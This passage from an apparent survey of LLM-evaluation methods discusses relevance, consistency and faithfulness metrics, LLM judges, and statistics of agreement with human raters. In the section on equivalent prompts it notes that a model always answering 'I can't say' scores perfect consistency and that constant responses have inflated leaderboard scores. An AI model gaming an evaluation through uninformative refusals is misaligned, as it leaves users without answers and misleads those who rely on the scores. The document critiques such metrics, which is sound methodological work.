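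A newer judge did better on a different task. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a recorded exchange with a pilot over San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 compared the models' replies with the real controller's and rated them from 1 to 5, overall and on six criteria such as safety and operational correctness. An expert then rated 180 of these replies. The Spearman correlation between GPT-5.5's and the expert's overall ratings was 0.67 for single replies and 0.86 for the ranking of the nine models.

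The expert also rated replies 0.79 points higher than the judge on average. The gap was 0.40 for replies that the judge had rated 4 or 5, and 1.44 for those it had rated 1 or 2. A company that discarded every reply the judge scored below 3 would lose many that the expert considered usable, even though the two broadly agree on which replies are better.

This agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because the expert could see the judge's scores while rating. The study used only one expert, so it couldn't measure agreement between experts. The expert also rated operational quality, which includes relevance but covers much more. For example, a controller would get a low rating either for answering "Roger" when the pilot needs a new radio frequency, which doesn't address the message, or for giving the wrong frequency, which addresses it incorrectly.

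Ghazanfari and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with scores that take less computation. The cosine between the embeddings of the model's reply and the real one, computed with the small model MiniLM, had a correlation of 0.09 with the judge's ratings of single replies. Nearly everything a controller says is about the same few subjects, so the embeddings are all similar and a topicality score can't distinguish between replies. ROUGE-L had a correlation of about 0.5 on single replies and 0.93 on the ranking of models, but these figures show agreement with GPT-5.5 rather than with a person.

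A result for one current judge model may not apply to another. In the interview study by Ivey, Field and Xiao, which did test relevance itself, GPT-5.4 agreed noticeably more closely with the annotators than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

### Why the results differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the task. Counting shared characters works when only one name is correct, because a good answer has to contain it. A single reference is not enough when a good reply could either accept or decline an invitation. Even small changes of task can matter. Oliva and colleagues describe three studies of ROUGE with different conclusions. Matching single words agreed least with human ratings on one set of news summaries and most on another dataset, while matching runs of three words did better on summaries of scientific articles. They also describe a study in which replacing the original references with summaries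 by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's agreement with human ratings of faithfulness, even though the models' summaries and the metric stayed the same.

The range of quality among the responses has a large effect that is easy to overlook. Suppose a metric's score equals the response's true quality plus a random error, and the human ratings are exact. The correlation between the two is then

r = σ_quality / √(σ_quality² + σ_error²)

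where σ is the standard deviation. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the responses vary in quality by 1.0, r is 0.89. If the responses are all good and vary by only 0.25, r is 0.45. The metric is exactly as accurate in both cases. This is probably what happened to the overlap scores on modern summaries, and in an extreme form to the Ragas formula in *ragR*.

Researchers can also widen the range on purpose, as Ghazanfari and colleagues did by including extra replies that the judge had rated poorly, to see whether the expert rejected them too. This is a sensible way to test a judge meant to catch bad replies, but it probably makes the correlation higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. The overlap scores in the 2016 dialogue study did badly even with a similar advantage, as a fifth of the replies were drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Oliva and colleagues cite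 a 2017 study in which overlap scores identified poor systems fairly well but could hardly tell medium ones from good ones. If that holds generally, such scores become less useful as models improve.

Some of the highest correlations, such as 0.87 for chrF in *CUS-QA* and 0.86 for GPT-5.5 on air traffic replies, are system-level. Averaging each system's scores raises the correlation.

Human ratings contain errors. Han and colleagues estimated that a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, and the average of three raters' scores 0.74 to 0.78. In standard measurement theory, a metric that matched true quality perfectly would have a correlation with the ratings equal to the square root of their reliability. At the low end of these estimates, that is about 0.70 for a single rater and 0.86 for the average of three, so a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.67 with one person's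 may have less room for improvement than it seems. Noisy ratings can't explain the 2016 results, though, because the two halves of that study's raters had a correlation of at least 0.95 with each other, while no metric got above 0.36.

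## Consistency metrics and their agreement with people

Consistency metrics compare statements within a response or conversation, answers to equivalent prompts, or a response with its source, whereas relevance scores grade one response at a time. The evidence from human raters is much better for some of these consistency comparisons than for others.

### Contradictions between statements

Older contradiction detectors are classifiers that take two sentences and predict whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, "The warranty excludes limescale damage" contradicts "The warranty covers limescale damage" and is neutral towards "The warranty lasts two years."

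Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, adapted this method to conversations, using only two labels, contradiction and no contradiction. They had crowd workers continue existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted an earlier one, which produced 17,713 examples. They then trained RoBERTa in two ways. One version read the whole conversation at once. The other paired the last message, uₙ, with each earlier message by the same speaker, uᵢ, and kept the highest probability:

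P(contradiction) = max over i of f(uᵢ, uₙ)

| Test | Accuracy, whole conversation | Accuracy, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by people | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| People talking to chatbots | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Written dialogues without the contradicted messages | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The third test removed the earlier message, so the last message no longer contradicted anything, yet the whole-conversation version still flagged about two-thirds of these dialogues. It had apparently learned what the last message of a contradictory dialogue tends to look like. The pairwise version avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't take the other speaker's messages into account. If a customer asks "Is limescale covered?" and then "So it's excluded?", the answers "No" and "Yes" are consistent, although they look contradictory as a pair.

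The first two tests contain equal numbers of contradictory and non-contradictory dialogues, whereas contradictions are rare in ordinary conversation. In the unfiltered chatbot logs, people had marked 381 of 8,933 messages as contradictions. The best detector found 74% of them, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so it flagged roughly 280 real contradictions and raised 900 false alarms. Nie and colleagues suggest that it could still be used for strict blocking, but it would then block about three acceptable replies for every contradictory one.

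Averages agreed better with people here too. Across chatbots, the detector's mean score had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. That agreement weakened when the detector was used to pick the chatbot's replies from 40 samples. The share of replies it flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from picking replies whose contradictions the detector missed.

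### Judges that compare turns

RoBERTa is an old model, and newer metrics mostly use LLM judges. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that play a patient, a student or a conversation partner. They defined three scores and compared each with human annotations:

- prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the assigned persona;
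- line-to-line consistency is the share of replies, after the first, that contradict no earlier reply;
- Q&A consistency checks whether answers inferred from the conversation match answers inferred from the persona. A patient described as avoiding crowds should not seem to enjoy large parties ten turns later.

With J = 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for a contradictory one, the line-to-line score for T replies is

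C = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (from t = 2 to T) min (over i < t) J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Because of the minimum, a single contradiction fails a reply, so the order of the answers greatly affects C. Suppose the kettle assistant answers the limescale question five times in one conversation and gets it wrong once. If the wrong answer comes last, three of the four scored replies pass and C is 0.75. If it comes first, every later reply contradicts it and C is 0. An assistant that immediately corrects itself and keeps to the correction therefore gets the worst possible score. That may be acceptable for a simulated patient with a fixed persona, but it is a poor rule for an assistant that should correct its mistakes.

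Whether a model should change its answer also depends on what the user has told it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B labelled what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. Its kappa with an expert was 0.52 on 320 responses. Two experts who labelled 100 of those responses had a kappa of 0.54, so Llama agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, though the categories were evidently hard for everyone. Even a perfect label would not show whether the model was right to give way, because that depends on whether the user was right.

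### Errors reported and errors made

A contradiction judge must also distinguish claims the writer makes from claims the writer only reports. "The returns desk lists limescale as covered, but the warranty excludes it" reports a false claim and rejects it. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Carson Rodrigues describes how a judge that failed to make this distinction led to a finding he later withdrew.

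A planner, a booking agent and an advisor, all agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination and airport. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent received everything its teammates wrote. The judge, GPT-4o mini, received six correct facts about the trip and listed the ones that each output contradicted. Its instructions were to count any incompatible statement as a contradiction. The score was the share of the six facts that the judge listed, averaged over eight outputs per trial.

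Sharing messages raised this score from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues interpreted the rise as contamination, in which one agent's error spreads to the others, and a June 2026 preprint had made the same claim about earlier runs. But when Rodrigues read the outputs, most of the teammates seemed to be reporting a conflict, along the lines of "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

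He settled on an analysis plan and had three new judges (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) label the saved outputs again. For each fact, the judges chose one of four labels: the output asserts a wrong value, attributes a wrong value to someone else, asserts the correct value, or doesn't address the fact. He used the majority label for each fact.

| Share of facts | No messages | Messages shared | Change |
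|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, any incompatible statement | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, any wrong value | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, wrong value attributed to someone else | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The increase came entirely from reports of other agents' errors. The data show no increase in asserted errors (95% interval for the change, −0.046 to +0.004). The new judges labelled 49 of the 50 outputs by the planner and the advisor under message sharing as attributing the wrong destination to another source, and the remaining one as giving the correct destination.

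The planner and the advisor wrote five of the eight outputs, and the booking agent's error affected two of the six facts. If all five outputs mentioned both wrong values without accepting either, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208, the largest distortion possible. The actual increase from these attributed errors was 0.204, so the team received almost the maximum penalty for pointing out a colleague's mistake and would have scored better if it had ignored it.

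The judge made the same error when the agents exchanged no messages. It flagged the trip length in all of the planner's outputs, but only 5% of them stated a wrong length. Nearly all the others included a note that the itinerary covered only part of the trip.

Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim, but the new result also has weaknesses. Only ten trials tested message sharing, and the human labels for a sample of 120 outputs are still pending. The three judges' agreement (a kappa of 0.763 for asserted errors) shows reliability, but they could all make the same mistake. The agents' prompts also asked them to flag discrepancies, which makes such reports more likely, but reports still increased in later trials without those requests.

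He ran the later trials both with and without the requests, 40 per condition, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. With the requests, message sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. Without the requests, it lowered the rate under both rules, by 0.082 and 0.020 respectively. Sharing may still spread a few errors, but none of these figures is close to the original +0.265.

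### Drift over long conversations

An assistant's behavior can also drift over a conversation without two of its statements ever contradicting each other. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured this in long coding sessions. They copied a session at some point, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. They asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift is

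drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

In one representative session, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. Drift often appeared by the first measurement rather than building up steadily.

The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 of their sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165. Judges from five model families disagreed even on the gap's direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed better about which models drift more, so such a score may be useful for comparing models, but a gap of 0.165 from one judge is weak evidence of how much a model drifts.

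It is also debatable whether this is inconsistency. The rating scale treats "I don't have preferences" as the proper answer, so a model that names Python loses points even if it never denied having preferences. Using a program to check whether models follow instructions avoids that problem. After real sessions, the four Anthropic models tested were more likely to break an instruction to output one command with no introduction or formatting. Several other models still followed the format but wrote far longer responses. A developer can verify these changes in instruction adherence without deciding what personality an assistant should have.

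*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures drift using the numbers a model's network computes as it processes a conversation. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, drift appeared most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations were generally stable. This seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, though the two studies used different models and measures. *ContextEcho* also interrupts the coding to ask a personal question, which may reveal a change that would not show in the coding itself.

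### Equivalent prompts and repeated samples

Suppose five customers ask the kettle assistant about limescale in five different ways. Four answers match and one differs. Five answers form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the four matching answers form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 agreeing pairs:

pairwise consistency = agreeing pairs / all pairs = 6/10 = 0.6

ParaRel, a 2021 dataset, applied this measure to fill-in-the-blank factual statements, where a program only had to check whether the model chose the same word each time. Free-text answers are harder to compare. "Is limescale covered?" and "Is limescale excluded?" need opposite answers to be consistent, so the comparison has to account for the question.

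The measure does not involve the right answer, or any answer:

| Five answers to the limescale question | Pairwise consistency | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four "No, it's excluded", one "Yes, it's covered" | 0.6 | 4 |
| Five "Yes, it's covered" | 1.0 | 0 |
| Five "I can't say" | 1.0 | 0 |
| Five descriptions of how to register the kettle | 1.0 | 0 |

Only the assistant with the lowest score is helpful. A model that always answers "I can't say" gets a perfect consistency score on every topic, and constant responses have also inflated scores on public leaderboards. Excluding refusals from the calculation would fix this problem, but a model that is consistently wrong could still score well. Consistency should therefore be reported alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered.

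The score also depends on the rule for summarizing agreement. The four-to-one split of five answers scores 0.6 by the share of pairs that match, 0.8 by the share of answers in the majority, and 0 if all five have to match. Dong and colleagues used the strictest of these rules, requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt.

LLM judges can be inconsistent, like the models they grade. Their verdicts can change when two answers swap places or when the instructions are reworded. Rodrigues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a paraphrased judge prompt, and its labels for asserted errors agreed well with those from the original wording (a kappa of 0.83). Yet the estimated effect of message sharing moved from −0.002 to +0.025, with an interval that excluded zero. Rewording a judge's prompt can therefore change a study's conclusion about a small effect, even when the individual labels are fairly consistent.

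Repeating one prompt tests the randomness in how a model picks its words. SelfCheckGPT is an earlier method of this kind. As Es and colleagues describe it, a model's sampled answers should have similar meanings if it has learned a fact, and are more likely to vary if the answers are made up.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this idea into a number. A classifier puts two answers into the same cluster if each entails the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k, then

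H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the five limescale answers are now samples from one prompt, all worded differently. Four mean "excluded" and one means "covered", so H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. If all five meant the same, H would be 0. Without clustering by meaning, they would count as five different answers and H would be ln 5, or 1.61.

Clustering removes differences in wording but can still penalize differences in detail. "The warranty excludes limescale and frost damage" entails "The warranty excludes limescale damage", but not the other way round, so a classifier that requires entailment in both directions separates them. Low entropy, like a high pairwise score, does not show that an answer is correct, because a model that learned a false fact in training may repeat it in every sample.

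Some variation is also desirable. A customer who asks twice for a funny name for a kettle probably wants two names. A customer who mentions that the kettle is ten years old should get a different answer about the warranty from one who bought it last week. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) tries to separate unwanted variation from sensible adaptation by putting different text before the same question. Filler words, spaces and punctuation shouldn't change the answer, but a major life event should change it a lot. The test also adds personal details that three annotators checked were irrelevant to the question, so people decide which differences count as faults before anyone computes a score. Without that step, a model can score well by ignoring what the user told it.

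### Claims and their source

Faithfulness compares a response with a source text. The usual method, which Ragas uses, has a language model split the response into claims and check each one against the source:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The response "No, the warranty excludes damage caused by limescale" scores 1/1. If it adds that descaling controls limescale, which isn't in the warranty, it scores 1/2. "I can't tell from what I have" makes no claims, so the formula gives 0/0.

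Es and colleagues found that the score, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, matched their annotators' choice in 95% of 50 pairs of answers. The task was fairly easy, since ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with the relevant Wikipedia text and the other without it. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, ran a harder test with a current version of Ragas and GPT-5.1, in which two experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 1. The judge's scores had Pearson correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 with the experts' scores, which is good agreement but clearly weaker than the experts' correlation of 0.96 with each other.

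Scores for individual answers also depended on which model was the judge. On 80 answers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar average scores (0.879 and 0.860), but the Spearman correlation between their scores was only 0.42. Longer answers scored lower. When Levy and colleagues had a model answer the same questions from the same sources, concise answers averaged 0.823 and detailed ones 0.644. They attribute this to longer answers containing more claims. But the score is the share of claims the judge finds supported, so extra claims lower it only if the judge finds them supported less often than the rest.

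Correlations over a range of answers can hide poor performance on the claims that matter most, which are the unsupported ones. Rehman and colleagues had two annotators and GPT-4o mini label 383 individual claims:

| Document | Judge's agreement with annotators | Judge's kappa with annotators | Annotators' kappa with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 90% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Social media brief | 93% | −0.01 | 0.62 |
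| *Alice* | 90% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Nearly all the claims were supported, so the high agreement again means little. But the annotators had much higher kappas with each other on the same imbalanced data. The judge and the annotators seldom flagged the same claims as unsupported, so these results give little reason to trust the judge as a hallucination detector.

A judge can also be too strict. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Ragas with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 20 tested responses a faithfulness score below 1, including five in which the author had found no unsupported claims. If any score below 1 counts as a flag, Ragas agreed with the author on the other 15 responses, as would any program that flagged everything.

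Better judges reduce these errors, but rare faults remain hard to detect reliably. In *Averaging Bias*, Qwen3-32B disagreed with an annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of supported sentences and 10% of unsupported ones, and 5% of the kettle assistant's sentences are unsupported. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

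## What agreement with human raters can and cannot show

How well a metric agrees with human raters depends on the raters and the responses as well as on the metric. Agreement can be low because the ratings are noisy or the responses are all about equally good, and it can be high even when the metric measures something other than relevance.

### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

If the errors in the metric's scores and in the human ratings are independent of each other and of the responses' true quality, they widen the spread of both sets of scores without adding to what the two have in common. This lowers the correlation:

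observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is the highest correlation that any metric can be expected to reach. Averaging several raters raises it. If one rater's scores have a reliability of R₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, applied this to the relevance ratings in SummEval. One expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.453, which gives 0.713 for the average of three experts' ratings. A judge with a reliability of 0.90 could therefore have a correlation of at most √(0.90 × 0.713) = 0.80 with that average. Narayanan's judge, Qwen2.5-32B, has no such noise because its scores come directly from the model's probabilities. Its maximum correlation is √0.713 = 0.84,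 and it reached 0.594. Dividing 0.594 by 0.84 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.70, so noise in the experts' ratings explains some of the shortfall from perfect correlation, but far from all of it.

The same formulas predict how this judge would look against other numbers of experts:

| Experts averaged | Reliability of their ratings | Ceiling | Correlation expected for this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
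| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The same judge would look much worse in a study with one rater per response than in a study with ten.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, but SummEval's experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones. If they copied each other's mistakes, those mistakes are counted as true quality and the estimated ceiling is too high.

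*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the individual ratings, even when some responses have more ratings than others. The method subtracts the variance due to disagreement between raters from the variance of the responses' average ratings, divides the result by the variance of the averages, and takes the square root. If the averages have a variance of 0.50 and disagreement accounts for 0.15 of it, the ceiling is √(0.35/0.50) ≈ 0.84. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

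The ceiling helps explain a low correlation. In Cumlin's example, a model that predicts the sound quality of speech recordings had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70, so noisy ratings explain part of the drop and the model's errors explain much of the rest.

The ceiling is also much higher than a typical human rater's correlation with the average rating. In a study of spoken English tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' fluency scores had a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. One trained rater correlated with that average at only about 0.62. A metric with a correlation of 0.70 would therefore beat the typical rater but still be far below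 the ceiling. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses a single-rater figure as its estimated "upper bound", and notes that models may exceed it.

### Raters who agree on something else

SummEval also has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from five crowd workers. Their average relevance ratings were more reliable than the experts' (0.822 against 0.713), so the ceiling on a metric's correlation with them is 0.91. Qwen2.5-32B's scores had a correlation of 0.073 with these ratings.

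The experts' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.072 with the crowd workers', so a weak judge can't be the explanation for its low agreement with the crowd workers. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the judge. Average agreement with the experts over all four qualities rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while agreement with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.053.

The crowd workers' ratings were consistent, but apparently didn't reflect the quality of the summaries. The choice of article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their ratings, while the choice among the 16 summarization systems explained about 1%, no more than expected by chance. For the experts' ratings, the system explained 18% to 34%. Narayanan can't say why the two groups differed, since they also followed different procedures. But anyone who had only the crowd ratings would have found them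 respectably reliable and concluded that the judge was useless.

### Reliability statistics for the judge

Developers who have no human ratings sometimes calculate the judge's reliability alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does this with a model from educational testing. Each response has an unknown quality θ, and the probability that the judge gives it a grade of at least k is

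P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a grade of at least k as a lower one, and α is how sharply its grades separate good responses from bad ones. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is β₄ = 1. A response with a quality of 1 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4. If a synonym in the prompt makes the judge stricter and raises the threshold to 1.5, the chance falls to 27%. The researchers used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own α and β, but a response's quality, θ, is the same across versions.

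In the study, a judge passes if its reliability is at least 0.7 and the precision of its grades varies by no more than 10% between prompt versions. For relevance on SummEval, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two others were reliable enough but too sensitive to the prompt. However, the model estimates θ entirely from the judge's own grades. If a judge always prefers long responses, the model treats length as part of quality, and the judge can still pass. Across the study's text tasks, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.2 to 0.5.

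The cutoff of 0.7 is also open to dispute. The researchers take a lower value to mean that a model lacks the basic ability to serve as a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality, so it depends on how much the responses differ. If the error variance is 0.25 and the variance in quality is 1, reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If the same judge grades more similar responses, whose variance in quality is only 0.25, reliability falls to 0.50.

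Zhu tested a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good responses from bad ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so an error-free judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

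Checked against the known marks, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A developer can tell from these error rates that the judge is too lenient, but not from a reliability of 0.52.

### Good rankings from poor scores

A metric can rank whole systems perfectly and be nearly useless on single responses. In this invented example, three assistants each answer four prompts, and a person and a metric rate every response from 1 to 5:

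| Assistant | Person's ratings | Metric's ratings | Person's average | Metric's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. Over the 12 responses, the correlation is 2/14, or 0.14. Within each assistant it is −1, because the metric gives the best response the lowest score. A developer could use this metric to choose assistant A, but would get A's worst response by picking the one with the highest score.

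Real metrics are rarely that extreme. When their system-level correlation is higher than their response-level correlation, the usual cause is random error that cancels out in the averages. Suppose the person's ratings are exact, the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the responses' quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the response-level correlation is 0.45. If the assistants' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and each average covers 100 responses, the standard deviation of the error in an average is only 0.1, and the system-level correlation is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.89.

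However, averaging doesn't remove a preference for one system's style. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested current judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses from anonymous models. They preregistered the prediction that judges would agree poorly with individual votes but rank the nine systems much as voters did, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8.

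| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau for nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 |

The prediction held for two judges but failed overall, because the median tau was 0.667. More data would not have fixed GPT-6 Luna's poor agreement with human voters. Of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, it failed to settle on the voters' choice in 16, even with up to 100 comparisons per pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on the voters' choice in 22 with 25 comparisons per pair.

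The kappas are probably a little too low. Han and Kim excluded votes for a tie but let the judges declare one. The judges did so in 12% to 22% of comparisons, and each of these ties counts as a disagreement. Each comparison also has only one vote. A high tau means that a judge shares the voters' preferences. It doesn't show that the cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 is a better judge of quality than Claude Opus 5.5.

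A high rank correlation can also hide errors among the systems that matter most. Ten systems form 45 pairs. A metric that reverses the top three and ranks the rest correctly gets 42 pairs right and 3 wrong, for a tau of 0.87. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if a judge can't tell the leading ones apart.

A high correlation also does not mean that a metric gives the same scores as people. In *FindLink* (2026), an LLM judge's average scores for 12 systems had a correlation of 0.958 with human averages, but the judge gave Hunyuan-7B 2.25 out of 5, while people gave it 3.48. With a pass mark of 3, the judge would have rejected a system that the human raters' scores would have passed.

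### When nearly every response is relevant

Most current assistants answer most questions, so a sample of their responses contains few irrelevant ones. Raw agreement and kappa can then point in opposite directions, as they did when Rehman and colleagues tested the Ragas formula. Suppose a person and a metric each mark 100 responses as relevant or irrelevant. The invented counts below compare a metric on ordinary traffic, another metric on a sample with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant responses, and a program that marks everything as relevant:

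| | Both "relevant" | Only person "relevant" | Only metric "relevant" | Both "irrelevant" | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric on ordinary traffic | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Metric on a balanced sample | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Relevant" every time, ordinary traffic | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In the first row, both raters use "relevant" 95% of the time, so kappa expects them to agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the responses. They agree on slightly less than that:

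κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

The last column is Gwet's AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement. If π is the average share of "relevant" marks, the estimate for two categories is 2π(1 − π), which is largest when the raters use both equally:

AC1 = (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

Supporters of Gwet's coefficient, AC1, reasonably object that kappa can be low when raters give nearly every item the same answer, even though raters who say "relevant" 95% of the time may be reading carefully and may be right. In Chen and colleagues' study of judges and scientific claims, three annotators checked edits that changed only a sentence's register. They agreed 97.6% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.324 because nearly every answer was the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rating summaries gave the same score 78.6% of the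 time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes AC1 and its version for ordered scales, AC2, as more stable on such lopsided data.

According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Vach and Gerke object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what the number estimates and does not repair kappa. This matters because a program that never reads the responses gets an AC1 of 0.95, as the last row of the table shows. For a metric meant to catch irrelevant responses, the most useful figures are the share of them it catches and the share of relevant responses it wrongly flags. On ordinary traffic, the metric catches none of the five irrelevant responses, a failure that is partly visible in kappa but not in AC1.

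Some published gaps between these statistics have causes other than skewed ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) recommends AC2 for legal search. It reports that GPT-4o agreed exactly with human raters on 56% of items, with a kappa of 0.35 and an AC2 of 0.78. Its AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, but its kappa apparently doesn't. Krippendorff's alpha, which can also give partial credit, was 0.70, so skewed ratings probably explain only a small part of the gap.

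*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges with expert votes on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 0.849 but a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but with two equally common outcomes, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to (0.849 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to ties, which are included in the benchmark's labels but, when people called them, are left out of the raw figure.

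### Keeping a verdict and changing it

Even a high kappa with good raters doesn't establish validity. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must do two things. It must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property in question unchanged, and change it when an edit changes the property. Take the kettle answer "No, the warranty excludes damage caused by limescale." Replacing "excludes" with "does not cover" shouldn't affect a relevance score. Replacing "limescale" with "frost" should, because the answer is still about the warranty but no longer addresses the question. They define two scores:

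invariance S = the share of property-preserving edits after which the judge keeps its verdict

sensitivity R = the share of property-changing edits after which the judge changes its verdict

They prove three claims about these scores:

- Any combination of S and R is possible, so a high S guarantees nothing about R. The proof constructs artificial judges, and real judges might still tend to have both or neither.
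- Each score is easy to achieve alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.
- The judge with the higher R can be the worse one, if it simply changes its verdict more readily. A fair comparison has to hold S at a similar level.

They also argue that no single number can separate valid judges from broken ones, which is too strong. A plain average gives both extreme judges 0.5, but a harmonic mean, like the one in OffTopicEval, gives both 0, although it does not show which of the two scores is low.

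For the test, one language model edited scientific sentences, changing only one thing each time, and another checked the edits. For example, "may improve performance in this basin" could become "may improve performance in all basins", a wider claim, or "improves performance in this basin", a more confident one. Three annotators then decided whether either version claimed more than its evidence supported, without knowing which was the original. The judges graded the sentences, and Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above.

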